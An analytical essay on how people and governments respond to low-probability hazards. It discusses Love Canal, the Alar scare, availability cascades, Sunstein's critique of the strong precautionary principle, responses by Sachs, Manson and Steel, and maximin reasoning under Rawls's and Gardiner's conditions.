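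In May 1980 newspapers reported on a leaked study that found chromosomal abnormalities in 11 of 36 residents. Some residents then held two EPA officials hostage, and the next day President Carter ordered the relocation of another 700 families. Later that year Congress passed the Superfund law, which provided $1.6 billion over five years to clean up waste sites across the country. By 1994 Congress had allocated $13.6 billion.

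Kuran and Sunstein concluded in 1999 that nobody had proved that the contamination ever posed a significant risk. Scientists had by then rejected the chromosome study as flawed. After taking 6,000 samples of soil, air and groundwater from the evacuated area and elsewhere, the EPA reported in 1982 that it had found no evidence of contamination. Follow-up studies by the state found no abnormal trends in residents' health, but Kuran and Sunstein's source for these is a booklet by the American Council on Science and Health about the "greatest unfounded health scares of recent times", which is not a neutral source.

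Studies of so small a community could also miss a risk worth regulating. If the 939 families included 3,500 people, and the site added 1 in 1,000 to each person's lifetime chance of cancer, it would cause three or four extra cancers. About 1,400 would occur anyway, since roughly 40 per cent of Americans get cancer at some point, so no survey of residents could detect the difference. Yet 1 in 1,000 is ten times the highest cancer risk that the EPA generally accepts. The evidence up to 1999 therefore counts against a large danger, but does not establish that the danger was too small to justify moving anyone.

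It is also doubtful that the residents were neglecting probability, because their health commissioner had told them they were in imminent peril and they believed it. Sunstein's charge fits Congress better, because Congress extended the response to sites across the country without carefully considering how likely each was to make people ill.

### Availability cascades and Alar

Kuran and Sunstein explain the Love Canal residents' beliefs as the product of what they call an availability cascade, in which people who voice a belief make it seem more plausible to others, who then voice it too. Suppose one resident, unsure about the site, hears a trusted neighbour call it dangerous and comes to agree. A third resident, inclined to doubt it, now hears the same claim from both and may not realise that one is only repeating the other. A fourth still has doubts but keeps quiet for fear of looking callous.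 Sunstein's (2001) review of work by the psychologist Paul Slovic, *The Laws of Fear*, cites a sociologist who complained of being made to feel like a paedophile for questioning the danger of mad-cow disease.

Some people start cascades deliberately. Kuran and Sunstein call them availability entrepreneurs and count Gibbs among them, along with companies that publicise enormous damages awards to win support for limits on lawsuits. Kuran and Sunstein accept that such campaigns often do good by drawing attention to problems the public has ignored.

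People in a cascade, like people who rely on the availability heuristic, have a view about how likely the harm is, so they are not neglecting probability. Those in the cascade have taken their view from others, which is reasonable when they know little themselves.

The scare over Alar, a pesticide used on apples, looks more like a cascade than probability neglect. In 1989 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, estimated that Alar would give cancer to 4,700 to 6,200 preschool children, or about 1 in 4,200 of those exposed. The television programme *60 Minutes* presented the claim in front of a picture of an apple with a skull and crossbones. Schools stopped serving apples, and one caller to a helpline asked whether to take apple juice to a toxic waste dump. The EPA then put the risk at 1 in 111,000, but apple sales had already collapsed, and the manufacturer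 withdrew Alar from the American market.

Parents who believed the NRDC's figure had good reason to buy other fruit, since 1 in 4,200 is a substantial risk of cancer for a child. Sunstein treats the episode as neglect because the EPA's lower estimate did little to calm people, but they may not have believed that estimate.

The EPA later reduced its estimate to 1 in 250,000, and a United Nations panel concluded that even this was too high and that Alar was not dangerous to people. Others still maintained in 1998 that the original alarm rested on solid science. Kuran and Sunstein doubt that withdrawing Alar would have passed a cost-benefit test, and point out that growers in Washington State alone lost at least $125 million in six months. But the panic caused those losses, and replacing Alar without one might have cost much less.

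The benefits of withdrawing Alar could also have been considerable. The NRDC's figures imply that between 20 and 26 million children were exposed. At the EPA's revised risk, 80 to 104 of them would get cancer from the exposure. If half of those cancers were fatal, preventing those deaths would be worth more than $500 million at the Department of Transportation's current value of a statistical life. The case against withdrawal therefore holds only if the United Nations panel was right, or if the alternatives were expensive or dangerous.

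### Dangers that nobody demands action on

The same psychology leaves other dangers unregulated. In the late 1980s the EPA compared the public's view of environmental health risks with that of its own experts. The public's top concerns included radioactive waste, nuclear accidents and hazardous waste sites, none of which the experts rated as high risks. The public put indoor air pollution and indoor radon at the bottom, but the experts rated both as high risks. The EPA noticed that its budget tended to match the public's priorities.

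With radon, newspapers have no event to report and the public has no company to blame. The insurance experiments found that many people treat a risk below some threshold as zero. If their neighbours are unconcerned too, the silence seems to confirm that there is nothing to fear. Sunstein calls this an "unavailability cascade", and its effects may be very large. Kuran and Sunstein observe that during the years of alarm about Love Canal, poor diet and lack of exercise received almost no attention as national problems, though by the 1990s researchers blamed them for about 300,000 American deaths a year.

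If a government wants people to take such dangers seriously, Sunstein advises it to use vivid images of the worst case and leave out the probabilities, as successful anti-smoking campaigns do. He thinks this is acceptable if the risk is serious and voters can hold the government to account. Reducing fear is harder, because discussing an unlikely danger tends to increase people's concern even when most of what they hear is reassuring. He therefore suggests that officials may do better to change the subject.

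Until 1986, American environmental law required agencies to include a worst-case analysis in some environmental impact statements, along with an indication of how probable the worst case was. The Reagan administration replaced this with a duty to consider unlikely harms only if real evidence supported them. The Supreme Court accepted the change in 1989, in a case about a development that might devastate a mule deer herd. Sunstein regards both sides as rational, because environmental groups wanted the attention that a worst case attracts and the government wanted to prevent an overreaction. But the narrower duty could lead to the opposite problem, since an agency that opened an estuary to supertankers might never have to study a catastrophic oil spill.

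### Making officials ask about probability

Sunstein's main remedy is to rely on institutions that must consider probability even when the public does not. The US Supreme Court had already moved in that direction in 1980, in a case about benzene, an industrial chemical that causes leukaemia. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) argued that it could regulate any substance it found to cause cancer. A plurality of the Court disagreed and required OSHA to show a "significant" risk. The plurality suggested that a 1 in 1 billion chance of cancer would not be significant, while a 1 in 1,000 chance might well be. OSHA later treated 1.64 in 1,000 as significant and said that 0.6 in 100,000 might be approaching a safe level.

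This test stops an agency from regulating merely because the word "cancer" is involved. However, an agency that applied only a threshold for individual risk could dismiss a small risk that millions of people share. Patt and Zeckhauser also warn that "bright lines" between safe and unsafe lead people to value a small improvement that crosses the line more than an equal improvement that does not.

Cost-benefit analysis avoids this problem because it counts everyone exposed, along with the cost of protecting them. In 1991 a federal appeals court struck down an EPA asbestos rule under a law that required such balancing. By the agency's own estimates, banning asbestos pipe would have cost between $43 million and $76 million for each life saved. Even without adjusting for inflation, that is at least three times the value the Department of Transportation now uses for a life saved.

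As further safeguards, Kuran and Sunstein propose that outside scientists review an agency's evidence, that a government website let people compare risks, and that a congressional committee rank dangers before legislators spend money on them. They also see some merit in state laws that let farmers sue people who knowingly spread falsehoods about their produce, but admit that such laws could deter people from reporting real hazards.

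All this requires a lot of trust in specialists, who have biases too. Slovic found that toxicologists in industry were far more optimistic about chemicals than those in government or universities. Sunstein replies that the toxicologists differed much less from one another than from the public.

Sunstein thinks officials should take even groundless fear into account, because frightened people suffer and may stop flying or opening their mail, which harms others. If information does not calm them, he would accept a cheap measure that does, even if it barely reduces the risk. Zeckhauser and Sunstein compare airport screening to police on horseback, whose hoofbeats may reassure the public more than a patrol car does, though the officers may catch fewer criminals. A rule that seems to ignore probability can therefore pass a cost-benefit test. But fear is hard to value in money, and regulating a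 harmless activity may convince people that it is dangerous.

### Does the public care about something else?

Slovic disputes the idea that the public is simply worse than experts at judging risk. He concluded from his surveys that experts mostly count expected deaths, while other people also care whether a risk is dreaded, potentially catastrophic, unfairly distributed, involuntary, uncontrollable, new, or a burden on future generations. He called the two outlooks "rival rationalities" and wrote that "each side must respect the insights and intelligence of the other".

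Sunstein doubts that these concerns explain much of the disagreement. Slovic's researchers gave participants a list of concerns to rate, so the participants did not raise them on their own. People may also rate a hazard as dreadful because they believe it kills many people. Smoking ranked 9th and marijuana 85th among Slovic's ninety hazards, although people choose both. Slovic's studies also show that people overestimate deaths from tornadoes and homicide and underestimate deaths from strokes and diabetes.

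Sunstein also retells the political scientist Howard Margolis's story of New York parents who demanded that asbestos be removed from schools. When the work closed the schools for weeks, many changed their minds. Margolis infers that they had not previously noticed the precaution's drawbacks.

These objections weaken Slovic's account of why people are afraid, but they do not make the concerns on the list unreasonable. Sunstein accepts that a government should take special care over risks that fall on children, involve great suffering or are hard to avoid. In its analysis of arsenic in drinking water, the EPA tested the effect of raising the value of the benefits by 7 per cent because people had not chosen the exposure and could not control it.

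Most of Slovic's list does not bear on probability neglect itself. Someone who thinks a death from cancer is three times as bad as a sudden death should pay three times as much to avoid it at any given probability. Dread explains that higher payment, but the payment should still rise almost in proportion to the risk, and dread does not explain why people fail to adjust it.

A weak response to probability can be reasonable when people also care about something that does not depend on it, such as being imposed on, which may lie behind the outrage studies. Suppose a resident would pay $50 to stop a company from dumping waste nearby without permission, however safe the waste is, plus $10 million multiplied by the probability that the waste would kill them. At a risk of 1 in 100,000, the resident would pay $50 + $100 = $150. At 1 in 1,000,000, they would pay $50 + $10 = $60. A tenfold difference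 in risk changes the payment by a factor of only 2.5, about the response that Sunstein found in the arsenic experiment, yet this resident has weighed the probability correctly. Surveys about wrongs that one party imposes on another may therefore overstate neglect. The electric shock experiment is harder to explain this way because the participants were imagining an experiment that they could pay to avoid.

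### Culture and error

In a 2005 blog post, *Secret Ambition of Cass Sunstein*, the legal scholar Dan Kahan described Sunstein's account as an "irrational weigher" model, a response to the "rational weigher" model. In *Fear of Democracy* (2006), a review of Sunstein's book *Laws of Fear*, Kahan, Slovic and colleagues argue instead that people disagree about risk because they judge it in ways that fit their views of how society should work. For example, someone who prizes free enterprise may doubt that a factory is poisoning the water, because admitting it would invite regulation, while someone who distrusts corporate power may readily believe it.

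If they are right, a dispute over a waste site is partly a dispute about what kind of society people want, and an expert who calls one side mistaken is taking part in it. Kahan and Slovic (2006), in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, say that such worldviews also influence experts, and that a commitment to democracy rules out simply dismissing the public's perceptions as errors. Yet the review also defends cost-benefit analysis on the ground that it hides the cultural stakes, and so may protect the law from a divisive politics in which each group tries to have its own values endorsed.

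In his reply, *Misfearing*, Sunstein (2006) argues that the process his critics call cultural cognition is a product of bounded rationality rather than an alternative to it. Bounded rationality means that people have limited information and limited ability to process it. Because they rely on those around them, different groups come to believe different things, much as in a cascade. This is a good answer where the disagreement is about facts, such as whether a chemical causes cancer, because the facts don't depend on anyone's politics. It does less to defend his remedy of handing the decision to experts, because it leaves open which experts to choose. Patt and Zeckhauser note that economists and ecologists tend to give opposite advice on climate change, and that each group considers itself rational and blames the other's training.

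The cultural critique applies when Sunstein extends the laboratory findings to politics, where he attributes fear to probability neglect when it may have come from people's values. It does not explain the laboratory findings themselves. Random assignment in the arsenic experiment should have given the groups similar worldviews on average, so culture cannot account for how little their answers changed with the risk.

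### Planning for what could happen

The sociologist Lee Clarke argues that rational people need not always think in probabilities. In *Worst Cases* he defends possibilistic thinking, which means planning based on what could happen, whatever its probability. He considers this reasonable for extreme events because past frequencies provide little information about them.

Evidence suggests that people who do state probabilities for rare events are too sure of themselves. Patt and Zeckhauser asked thousands of people to estimate quantities, such as the length of the Congo River, by giving a range wide enough that the truth would fall outside it only 2 per cent of the time. The truth fell outside more than a third of the time. Professional financial analysts also underestimate the chance of unusual outcomes. We have too little experience of global catastrophes to tell whether an event that people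 give a 1 in 1,000 chance really has a chance of 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000.

Sunstein had already conceded Clarke's objection for cases in which people cannot assign probabilities. But possibilistic thinking gives a government no way to choose which of the many possible disasters to prepare for, or how much to spend. It is also a poor guide when there is a long record of past accidents. American commercial aviation had 0.011 fatal accidents per million miles flown in 1960 and 0.0005 in 1995, and that history was good evidence about the danger of mechanical failure.

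Past casualties were weak evidence of the risk of terrorism after September 2001. The anthrax letters sent that autumn killed only a few people, and Sunstein calls the public's fear disproportionate. But he also says that extensive precautions may have been justified, because officials faced an unknown probability of a major health problem. People opening their mail that October could not tell from the number already infected how many more letters were on the way.

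## Does a strong precautionary principle forbid every option?

Sunstein's argument that the strong precautionary principle gives regulators no guidance does not depend on probability neglect. It has three premises:

1. The principle forbids any step that might cause serious harm, unless someone shows that the step is safe.
2. Regulating an activity might cause serious harm, and nobody can show that it won't.
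3. Leaving the activity alone might also cause serious harm, and nobody can show that it won't.

The principle therefore forbids both. The same reasoning applies to half-measures, so Sunstein describes the principle as "forbidding inaction, stringent regulation, and everything in between".

A more familiar objection is that precautions against every remote danger would bankrupt a country. Sunstein thinks this objection is incomplete, because a government that impoverished its citizens would expose them to a serious risk, which the principle should also forbid.

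The principle does not contradict itself, however. The second and third premises are empirical claims, and if some option carried no plausible danger, the principle would recommend it. The argument depends on how rare such options are and how much evidence a danger needs to count. Sunstein sets the threshold at minimal scientific plausibility, which speculative harms from a new technology and from regulating it can both meet.

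### How precautions cause harm

In 2001 the US government was deciding whether to cut the legal limit for arsenic in drinking water from 50 parts per billion to 10. Estimates of the deaths from keeping the old limit ranged from five to 112 a year. The new limit, which the EPA eventually adopted, would cost more than $200 million a year. Christine Todd Whitman, then head of the EPA, said that the cost of removing arsenic had already forced some water companies to close, leaving people to dig wells with even worse water. Economists use the term "substitute risk" for a danger that a regulation creates or increases.

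The cost may also cause deaths. Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, points out that richer people tend to be healthier, so a rule that raises prices or destroys jobs could shorten lives. Estimates of how much regulatory spending leads to one death range from $7 million to $50 million. At those rates, spending $200 million a year on the arsenic limit would cause between 4 and 29 deaths a year. On balance, the new limit might therefore save more than 100 lives a year or cause about 24 deaths a year.

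Sunstein does not endorse any of these estimates, and researchers dispute both the size of the effect and how it works. Part of the link between wealth and health exists because illness reduces what people earn. But the paralysis argument requires only that the harm be plausible, since the principle then counts against almost any expensive regulation.

A ban on genetically modified food illustrates a different kind of harm, the loss of benefits. It might prevent the damage to ecosystems and human health that opponents fear, but it might also deprive people in poor countries of cheaper and more nutritious food, such as "golden rice", which scientists engineered to supply vitamin A. Sunstein argues only that people could die either way, not that the benefits outweigh the risks. Drug regulators face the same problem, because long trials protect patients from dangerous medicines but delay medicines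 that would save lives.

Banning one hazard can lead people to use a hazardous substitute. A nuclear reactor might have a catastrophic accident, but a country that bans reactors may burn more coal, which pollutes the air and warms the climate. The EPA's attempt to ban asbestos raised a similar problem, since some of the likely replacements were known to cause cancer.

Sometimes it is unclear which assumption is the cautious one. When evidence about low doses of a toxic chemical is poor, the EPA makes the seemingly prudent assumption that the danger shrinks in proportion to the dose but never disappears. Some researchers, however, believe that many substances that harm people in large doses benefit them in small ones. If they are right, very strict limits could make people ill. Similarly, when the Soviet Union moved 400,000 people after the Chernobyl disaster, it reduced their exposure to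 radiation but may have caused anxiety, depression and suicide. Sunstein doubts that the evacuation clearly did more good than harm to people's health.

These examples show that precautions can be dangerous, but critics of regulation may count side effects selectively. *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (Sachs 2011) discusses work by Samuel Rascoff and Richard Revesz, who found that such critics looked for unintended harms and neglected unintended benefits. For instance, cutting carbon dioxide emissions also tends to cut sulphur dioxide and ozone. Sachs adds that side effects such as the switch to private wells are easy to name but very hard to measure, because nobody knows how many households would switch or how dirty their wells would be. Opponents of a rule can therefore use a speculative side effect to frighten legislators out of acting on a danger that scientists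 have documented.

### Why the principle seems to give advice

Sunstein argues that people find the principle useful, even though it forbids every option, because they notice only some of the risks and think it forbids only the options that carry those risks. Governments are selective too. Jonathan Wiener and Michael Rogers compared American and European practice and found that Europe had been more cautious about hormones in beef, while the United States had been more cautious about mad cow disease. Sunstein considers this selectivity unavoidable because no society can be highly precautionary about every risk at once.

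Loss aversion partly explains why people apply the principle to some risks and not others. People dislike a loss more than they like an equal gain, and in experiments those who had been given a coffee mug valued it far more than those who had not. A hazard from a new crop feels like a loss, while the meals that a ban would prevent are a forgone gain and attract less attention. People also tolerate familiar dangers such as driving better than new ones of the same size.

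Many people also believe that nature is benign and that danger comes mainly from human interference. In one survey, 85 per cent of toxicologists disagreed that natural chemicals are generally less harmful than man-made ones. One estimate attributed 1,265 cancer deaths a year in England to ionising radiation, only 25 of them to radiation from human sources. Someone who overlooks natural hazards will think that the principle clearly counts against pesticides, and will not ask what harm insects or moulds would cause if pesticides were not used.

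Availability and probability neglect work together in the case of nuclear power. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island gave Americans a vivid example of what could go wrong. France relied heavily on reactors but had no comparable accident, and no strong movement to ban them developed there. Once people have a disaster in mind, probability neglect can keep their attention on it, however unlikely it is, and away from the steady harm from coal.

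Sunstein gives most weight to system neglect, the failure to see how a change in one place affects everything connected to it. The German psychologist Dietrich Dörner asked people to choose policies to improve life in a simulated region, and a computer projected the results over decades. Many participants, including highly educated ones, caused disasters. They increased the number of cattle without foreseeing overgrazing, or drilled wells without foreseeing the effects on energy and the environment. Those who did well either anticipated the whole range of effects or took small steps they could reverse.

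Opinion polls from the late 1990s suggest that voters overlook costs in much the same way. About 63 per cent of Americans agreed that environmental improvements must continue "regardless of cost", and 59 per cent supported the Kyoto treaty on global warming. But 52 per cent said they would not support the treaty if it cost the average household an extra $50 a month, and only 11 per cent would support it at $100 or more.

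The polls show that many people do not think about costs until someone mentions them, but not that supporters of the precautionary principle are especially prone to this. Some of the same biases also work against precaution. Sachs cites the legal scholar David Dana, who argues that people are reluctant to accept a certain loss now to avoid an uncertain loss later, and that the principle may help correct this. Sunstein accepts that officials may ignore distant dangers and that people are often too optimistic. Dörner's successful participants, who took small and reversible steps, were also cautious in a way that many defenders of the principle would recognise.

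The explanation may also be a problem for Sunstein's own remedy, cost-benefit analysis. In *Cognitive bias and the precautionary principle*, the philosopher Steve Clarke (2010) criticises the core argument of *Laws of Fear*, starting from its claim that bias makes people overlook possible outcomes. If the bias is that pervasive, it should also affect analysts who list costs and benefits. The best reply is that cost-benefit analysis requires a written list, which other people can check for omissions. But an equally thorough list would also improve decisions under a precautionary rule.

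### Who holds the strong version?

Sachs argues that Sunstein's definition of the strong principle is a caricature. He says it echoes two obscure statements, one of them Senate testimony by the president of Friends of the Earth, and that both have had little influence on American regulation. He notes that Sunstein himself wondered whether the strong principle was "a position that no one is ultimately willing to hold".

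Sachs proposes a more moderate rule. When an activity or product poses a serious threat to health or the environment, the government should presume in favour of regulating it, even if scientists do not fully understand the threat. Anyone who wants to carry out the activity or sell the product can overcome the presumption by showing that the risk is acceptable, even if some risk remains. Until then, the restriction may be a warning label rather than a ban. Applegate's *The Taming of the Precautionary Principle* similarly describes the core of the principle as restricting activities with uncertain but potentially serious consequences until the uncertainty is largely resolved.

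The charge of caricature is partly fair. Sunstein's version is stricter than most wordings that governments have adopted, and he does not object to the European Commission's 2000 account of the principle, under which officials should keep precautions proportionate and examine the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting. But he did not invent the extreme position. The Wingspread participants did not limit their rule to serious threats, and they wanted a precautionary approach to "all human endeavors". Regulation is a human endeavour, so that wording would require a regulator to take precautions against the regulation too.

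Other critics of Sunstein concede more. Mandel and Gathii (2006), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis versus the Precautionary Principle*, accept that his critique has merit and recommend reconceiving the principle to avoid it. But they argue that his alternative neither solves the problems of cost-benefit analysis nor brings social values into decisions about threats.

Limiting the principle to serious threats does not stop it from forbidding every option, because coal smoke and reactor accidents are both serious. Sachs's rule escapes the paralysis argument because it covers only people who want to do something risky, whereas the argument's first premise covers every step anyone might take, including the government. An official who refuses permission has therefore followed Sachs's rule, even if people die as a result. The rule can then guide decisions, but it requires a reason for treating deaths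 that follow from a refusal differently from deaths that follow from an approval.

### Why put the burden on whoever creates the risk?

Sachs's best reason is that the burden of proof affects how much companies learn about the risks of their products. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, the EPA had to prove that a chemical posed an "unreasonable risk" before restricting it. Manufacturers therefore had little to gain from studying their products and might lose a lot if they found a problem. Sachs reports that after 35 years, basic toxicity data existed for only a few thousand of the 84,000 chemicals that companies had put on the market, and that the EPA had managed to restrict five. (Congress overhauled the act in 2016.) The European Union, by contrast, made companies submit toxicity data for any chemical they made or imported in quantities of ten tons or more, under the slogan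 "No Data, No Market".

The paralysis argument is about what the principle recommends given the available evidence, so it does not address Sachs's concern about who will produce the evidence. An economist who cares only about expected value could favour his rule if better information were worth more than the delay.

Sachs also argues on moral grounds that companies that profit from exposing the public to danger should have to justify the exposure. This argument is most persuasive when the victims did not agree to the exposure and cannot easily sue, as when a chemical causes cancer decades later and nobody can trace the source. It is weaker when the people who bear the cost of the precaution are poorer than those it protects. Sunstein cites European limits on aflatoxin, a natural carcinogen found in nuts and cereals. The limits were expected to prevent one death a year in the European Union,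 where about 33,000 people a year died of liver cancer. World Bank economists estimated that the limits would cut African exports of cereals, dried fruit and nuts to the EU by 64 per cent.

Sachs cites existing laws that resemble his rule as evidence that it works. American companies cannot sell a new drug until they have convinced the Food and Drug Administration that it is safe and effective, yet the country has developed an extremely innovative drug industry. Makers of pesticides and operators of hazardous waste facilities also need permission in advance. These systems clearly do not forbid everything, but the drug industry's survival does not show whether they prevent more deaths than they cause.

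Medical licensing is a more revealing example. Every American state requires doctors to have a licence, although this limits the number of doctors. When Sachs wrote, 65 million Americans lived in areas short of health professionals, and those areas needed 16,643 more primary care doctors. He asks whether anyone would call licensing and not licensing equally precautionary. Hardly anyone would, but probably because most people believe that untrained surgeons would kill more patients than the shortage does. If so, legislators have still weighed one risk against another, but once for the whole profession rather than for each applicant.

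International negotiators did something similar with the insecticide DDT. Critics of the precautionary principle often cite DDT because a ban protects wildlife and health but may allow malaria to spread. The Stockholm Convention of 2001 banned DDT but made an exception for countries that register to use it against mosquitoes. Sachs concludes, correctly, that a precautionary law can deal with risks on both sides. But the negotiators had to decide that malaria mattered enough to justify an exception, and they could not have derived that from the rule about the burden of proof.

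Sachs wants his rule applied only to some risks. Screening every risk would require a large bureaucracy, and ordinary lawsuits deal reasonably well with dangers such as power tools. Some dangers also have no one to carry the burden of proof. His examples include natural disasters, contagious disease and old hazardous waste sites, like the one in Sunstein's opening story. The same is true of naturally occurring arsenic in groundwater. In those cases the government must decide how much protection to provide, and a rule about who has to prove safety does not help it decide.

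### A choice of power stations

Critics often argue that weak versions of the precautionary principle are trivial and that strong versions rule out the precautions they require. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent*, a paper in *Risk Analysis*, describes this dilemma. An invented example can test whether any version in between is useful. A country has to replace an old power station, and officials are comparing four options over the next 40 years. The nuclear and coal stations would cost the same.

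| Option | Possible deaths over 40 years | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear station | 10,000 in a single accident | The chance is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 |
| Coal station | 1,200 from air pollution | Almost certain |
| No new station | More than 1,000 from power cuts | Plausible, but nobody can estimate the chance |
| Wind farms with storage | 60 to 430 because they cost $3 billion more | Disputed |

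The last row uses the estimates of one death for every $7 million to $50 million of spending. Under Sunstein's definition, a plausible harm is enough to forbid an option, so the principle forbids all four.

In *Formulating the Precautionary Principle* (2002), the philosopher Neil Manson divides each version of such a rule into a damage condition (how bad the harm must be), a knowledge condition (how good the evidence must be) and a remedy (what to do if both are met). Suppose the damage condition is at least 1,000 deaths, the knowledge condition is that scientists can describe a credible way those deaths could happen, and the remedy is prohibition. The rule now excludes nuclear power, coal and doing nothing, so the country should build wind farms.

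That advice is clear, but it depends on the rule's thresholds and on the options available to the officials. If the damage threshold is 50 deaths, the rule excludes the wind farms too and so forbids every option. If it stays at 1,000 but the harm has to be more likely than not, the rule excludes only coal. Without the wind farms, the original rule would exclude everything, which is a good reason to look at alternatives, as the Wingspread participants insisted. A strong principle forbids every option only when every option meets its thresholds.

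Manson uses his scheme to analyse the principle, not to defend it. He then criticises a version in which the mere possibility of a catastrophe justifies a precaution, because this reasoning resembles Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of infinite reward is a reason to believe in God. Just as one can imagine other gods who would punish that belief, one can imagine a catastrophe that the precaution would cause. Requiring better evidence rules out these imagined catastrophes, but it must also rule out any speculative dangers that supporters of precaution wanted to guard against.

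Setting the thresholds also involves a judgement about costs and benefits. By choosing 1,000 deaths instead of 50, the officials accept that the expense of the wind farms may kill up to 430 people, in return for avoiding a remote chance of 10,000 deaths. They may not notice that they have made this trade, which a cost-benefit analyst would have to defend openly.

Under Sachs's rule, each developer must apply for a licence, and the legislature decides what they have to prove. Suppose they must show that a station will cause no more than 100 expected deaths. The nuclear developer can meet this standard, since a 1 in 1,000 chance of 10,000 deaths is 10 expected deaths, but the coal developer cannot. The wind developer also passes if the legislature does not count deaths caused by the extra cost of wind power. If the legislature instead excluded any station where a single accident could kill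 1,000 people, coal would pass and nuclear power would fail. The standard, more than the rule, therefore determines which stations are allowed. Sachs accepts that legislators must supply the standard, and would even let them use a cost-benefit test that the developer has to pass.

Leaving a power station unbuilt requires no permit. If every developer fails to get a permit to build, the country has power cuts, although no official has compared their dangers with those of the stations. A legislature could guard against this by granting exceptions, as the negotiators did for DDT, but only if it foresaw the problem.

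Another philosopher, Daniel Steel, addresses this more directly in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015). He requires precautions to be proportionate, which means they must be consistent and efficient. A precaution is consistent if the version of the principle that recommends it does not also recommend against it. Efficiency means that the government should prefer less costly precautions among those that are consistent.

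Take again the rule against any credible way of killing at least 1,000 people, and suppose the government responds by banning nuclear power. If the country would burn coal instead, the ban would lead to 1,200 deaths, so the rule forbids the ban too. If the country would build wind farms instead, the rule allows the ban. The rule would also allow nuclear power if engineers could add a stronger containment building for $500 million, so that no credible accident would kill more than 500 people. The total would stay below 1,000 even with the 10 to 71 deaths that the expense might cause. The containment building costs much less than the wind farms, so the safer reactor is the more efficient choice.

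Steel's test prevents the paralysis without exempting the government's own actions. It requires officials to predict what people will do after a ban, and it still needs a threshold for harm. But officials do not have to put a price on a life or estimate the chance of an accident they have judged credible.

Steel's version can also give different advice from a cost-benefit analysis. The containment building would reduce expected deaths from between 1 and 10 to between 0.05 and 0.5. Counting only deaths, at the Department of Transportation's value of $14.2 million for each one prevented, that reduction is worth between about $13 million and $135 million, far less than the building's $500 million cost. Sunstein argues that once defenders amend the principle to avoid paralysis, it becomes "much less distinctive" and starts to look like a weighing of costs and benefits. Steel's version remains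 distinctive here because it still recommends the building, so its defenders have to explain why 10,000 deaths at once should count for more than their expected value, or why officials should not trust the estimated probability.

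## When is choosing by the worst case reasonable?

Sunstein thinks that officials should sometimes give a catastrophe more weight than its expected value, and that sometimes they have no reliable estimate of its probability. His Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle is meant for both situations. It allows extra precaution only against catastrophic harms and takes the precaution's cost into account. When nobody can assign a probability to the catastrophe, it draws on maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

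Maximin avoids the paralysis problem because it ranks the options instead of testing each one separately. In the power station example, it selects the wind farms, whose worst case is 430 deaths. But if the country could build only a nuclear or a coal station, maximin would select coal, because a reactor accident could kill more people than coal pollution. The country would then accept 1,200 almost certain deaths to avoid at most 10 expected ones. A government that follows maximin when it has usable probabilities is neglecting probability as a matter of policy. The rule can therefore be defended only under special conditions, which Sunstein has described differently over the years.

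### How Sunstein's rule changed

In *Reconstructing the Precautionary Principle — and Managing Fear*, a chapter of *Laws of Fear*, Sunstein (2005) proposed an Anti-Catastrophe Principle for catastrophic risks whose probability nobody can state. He wrote that regulators facing such risks "might well do best to follow maximin". Elsewhere that year, he added four qualifications: a precaution should not create catastrophic risks of its own, it should be the cheapest way to reduce the danger, it should spare the people least able to pay, and its extent should depend on its cost.

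When Sunstein renamed the rule in 2006, he also widened it to recommend precautions against the worst case whenever catastrophic outcomes are possible. Only one of its three foundations, the distinction between risk and uncertainty, requires the probability to be unknown. The other two, public underestimation and political delay, apply even when experts can state the odds. Farber (2012) notes in *Uncertainty* that Sunstein offered several increasingly stringent versions of the principle.

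Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, was much warier. He called maximin "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" in general, because it is likely to make people worse off, but described four situations in which it is attractive. In two of them, the worst case is likely enough or bad enough for an ordinary expected-value calculation to justify eliminating it, so maximin adds nothing to cost-benefit analysis. The other two are Knightian uncertainty and probability distributions with "fat tails", in which extreme outcomes are unusually likely. He also warned that a new technology may offer a small or unknown chance of a "miracle", an extraordinary benefit that could be the mirror image of the worst case.

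In 2005 the cost of a precaution was a qualification to a rule about worst cases, but the 2024 essay on Knightian uncertainty makes it half of the rule. Sunstein lists three ways eliminating the worst case can cause serious problems: it may impose high risks and costs, remove large benefits or possible miracles, or create uncertain risks.

### Rawls's conditions and Gardiner's principle

The philosopher John Rawls gave maximin its best-known defence in *A Theory of Justice*. Rawls imagines people choosing the basic principles of their society without knowing what place they will occupy in it. He argues that they should choose by the worst case because their situation has three features:

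- They cannot assign reliable probabilities to the outcomes.
- They care little about anything they might gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees them.
- The alternatives could lead to outcomes that they could hardly accept.

Rawls offered the rule only as a rough guide for special circumstances, and thought it most plausible when all three features are present to the highest degree. Sunstein compares a choice with these features to a bet in which a person can lose but cannot win anything worth having.

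In 2006 another philosopher, Stephen Gardiner, used these features to define what he calls the Rawlsian core precautionary principle, which says that a government should take precautions to avoid the worst case when all three are present. In his example, someone who chooses option A will either receive $100 or be shot, while someone who chooses option B will either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist. Someone following maximin would choose B, because being shot is worse than a slap on the wrist.

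Sunstein points out that probabilities could reverse that answer. Suppose that A is 99.99999 per cent certain to pay the $100, while B is 99.99999 per cent certain to bring the slap. The chance of being shot is 1 in 10 million. Even if the shot would be fatal, that risk costs $1.42 at the Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life, so A is the better deal. Gardiner's example works only because the chooser doesn't know the probabilities.

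Gardiner also requires the threats to be realistic. Without this condition, maximin would be open to Manson's objection that people can imagine a catastrophe resulting from any option. Steve Clarke (2009), in *New Technologies, Common Sense and the Paradoxical Precautionary Principle*, retells one of Manson's stories, in which cutting American carbon emissions under the Kyoto treaty causes a global depression, then chaos, and finally a dictatorship. Gardiner's condition lets officials dismiss that story while still considering the better-supported dangers of climate change. But calling a threat unrealistic means judging it very improbable, so officials who knew nothing about probabilities could not apply the principle. It suits people who know a little about them but not enough to calculate an expected value.

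Gardiner believes climate change meets all of Rawls's conditions. The climate system is too complex for reliable estimates of the size and timing of the damage, the damage could be catastrophic, and the world economy could manage the cost of stabilising emissions. He thinks there is a reasonable case that genetically modified crops meet the conditions too. The social theorist Jon Elster made a similar argument about nuclear power, which applies if the alternatives have equally good best outcomes. Sunstein remarks that both examples now look badly out of date. If the fears about crops and reactors were excessive, a country that followed maximin has gone without cheap food or low-carbon electricity.

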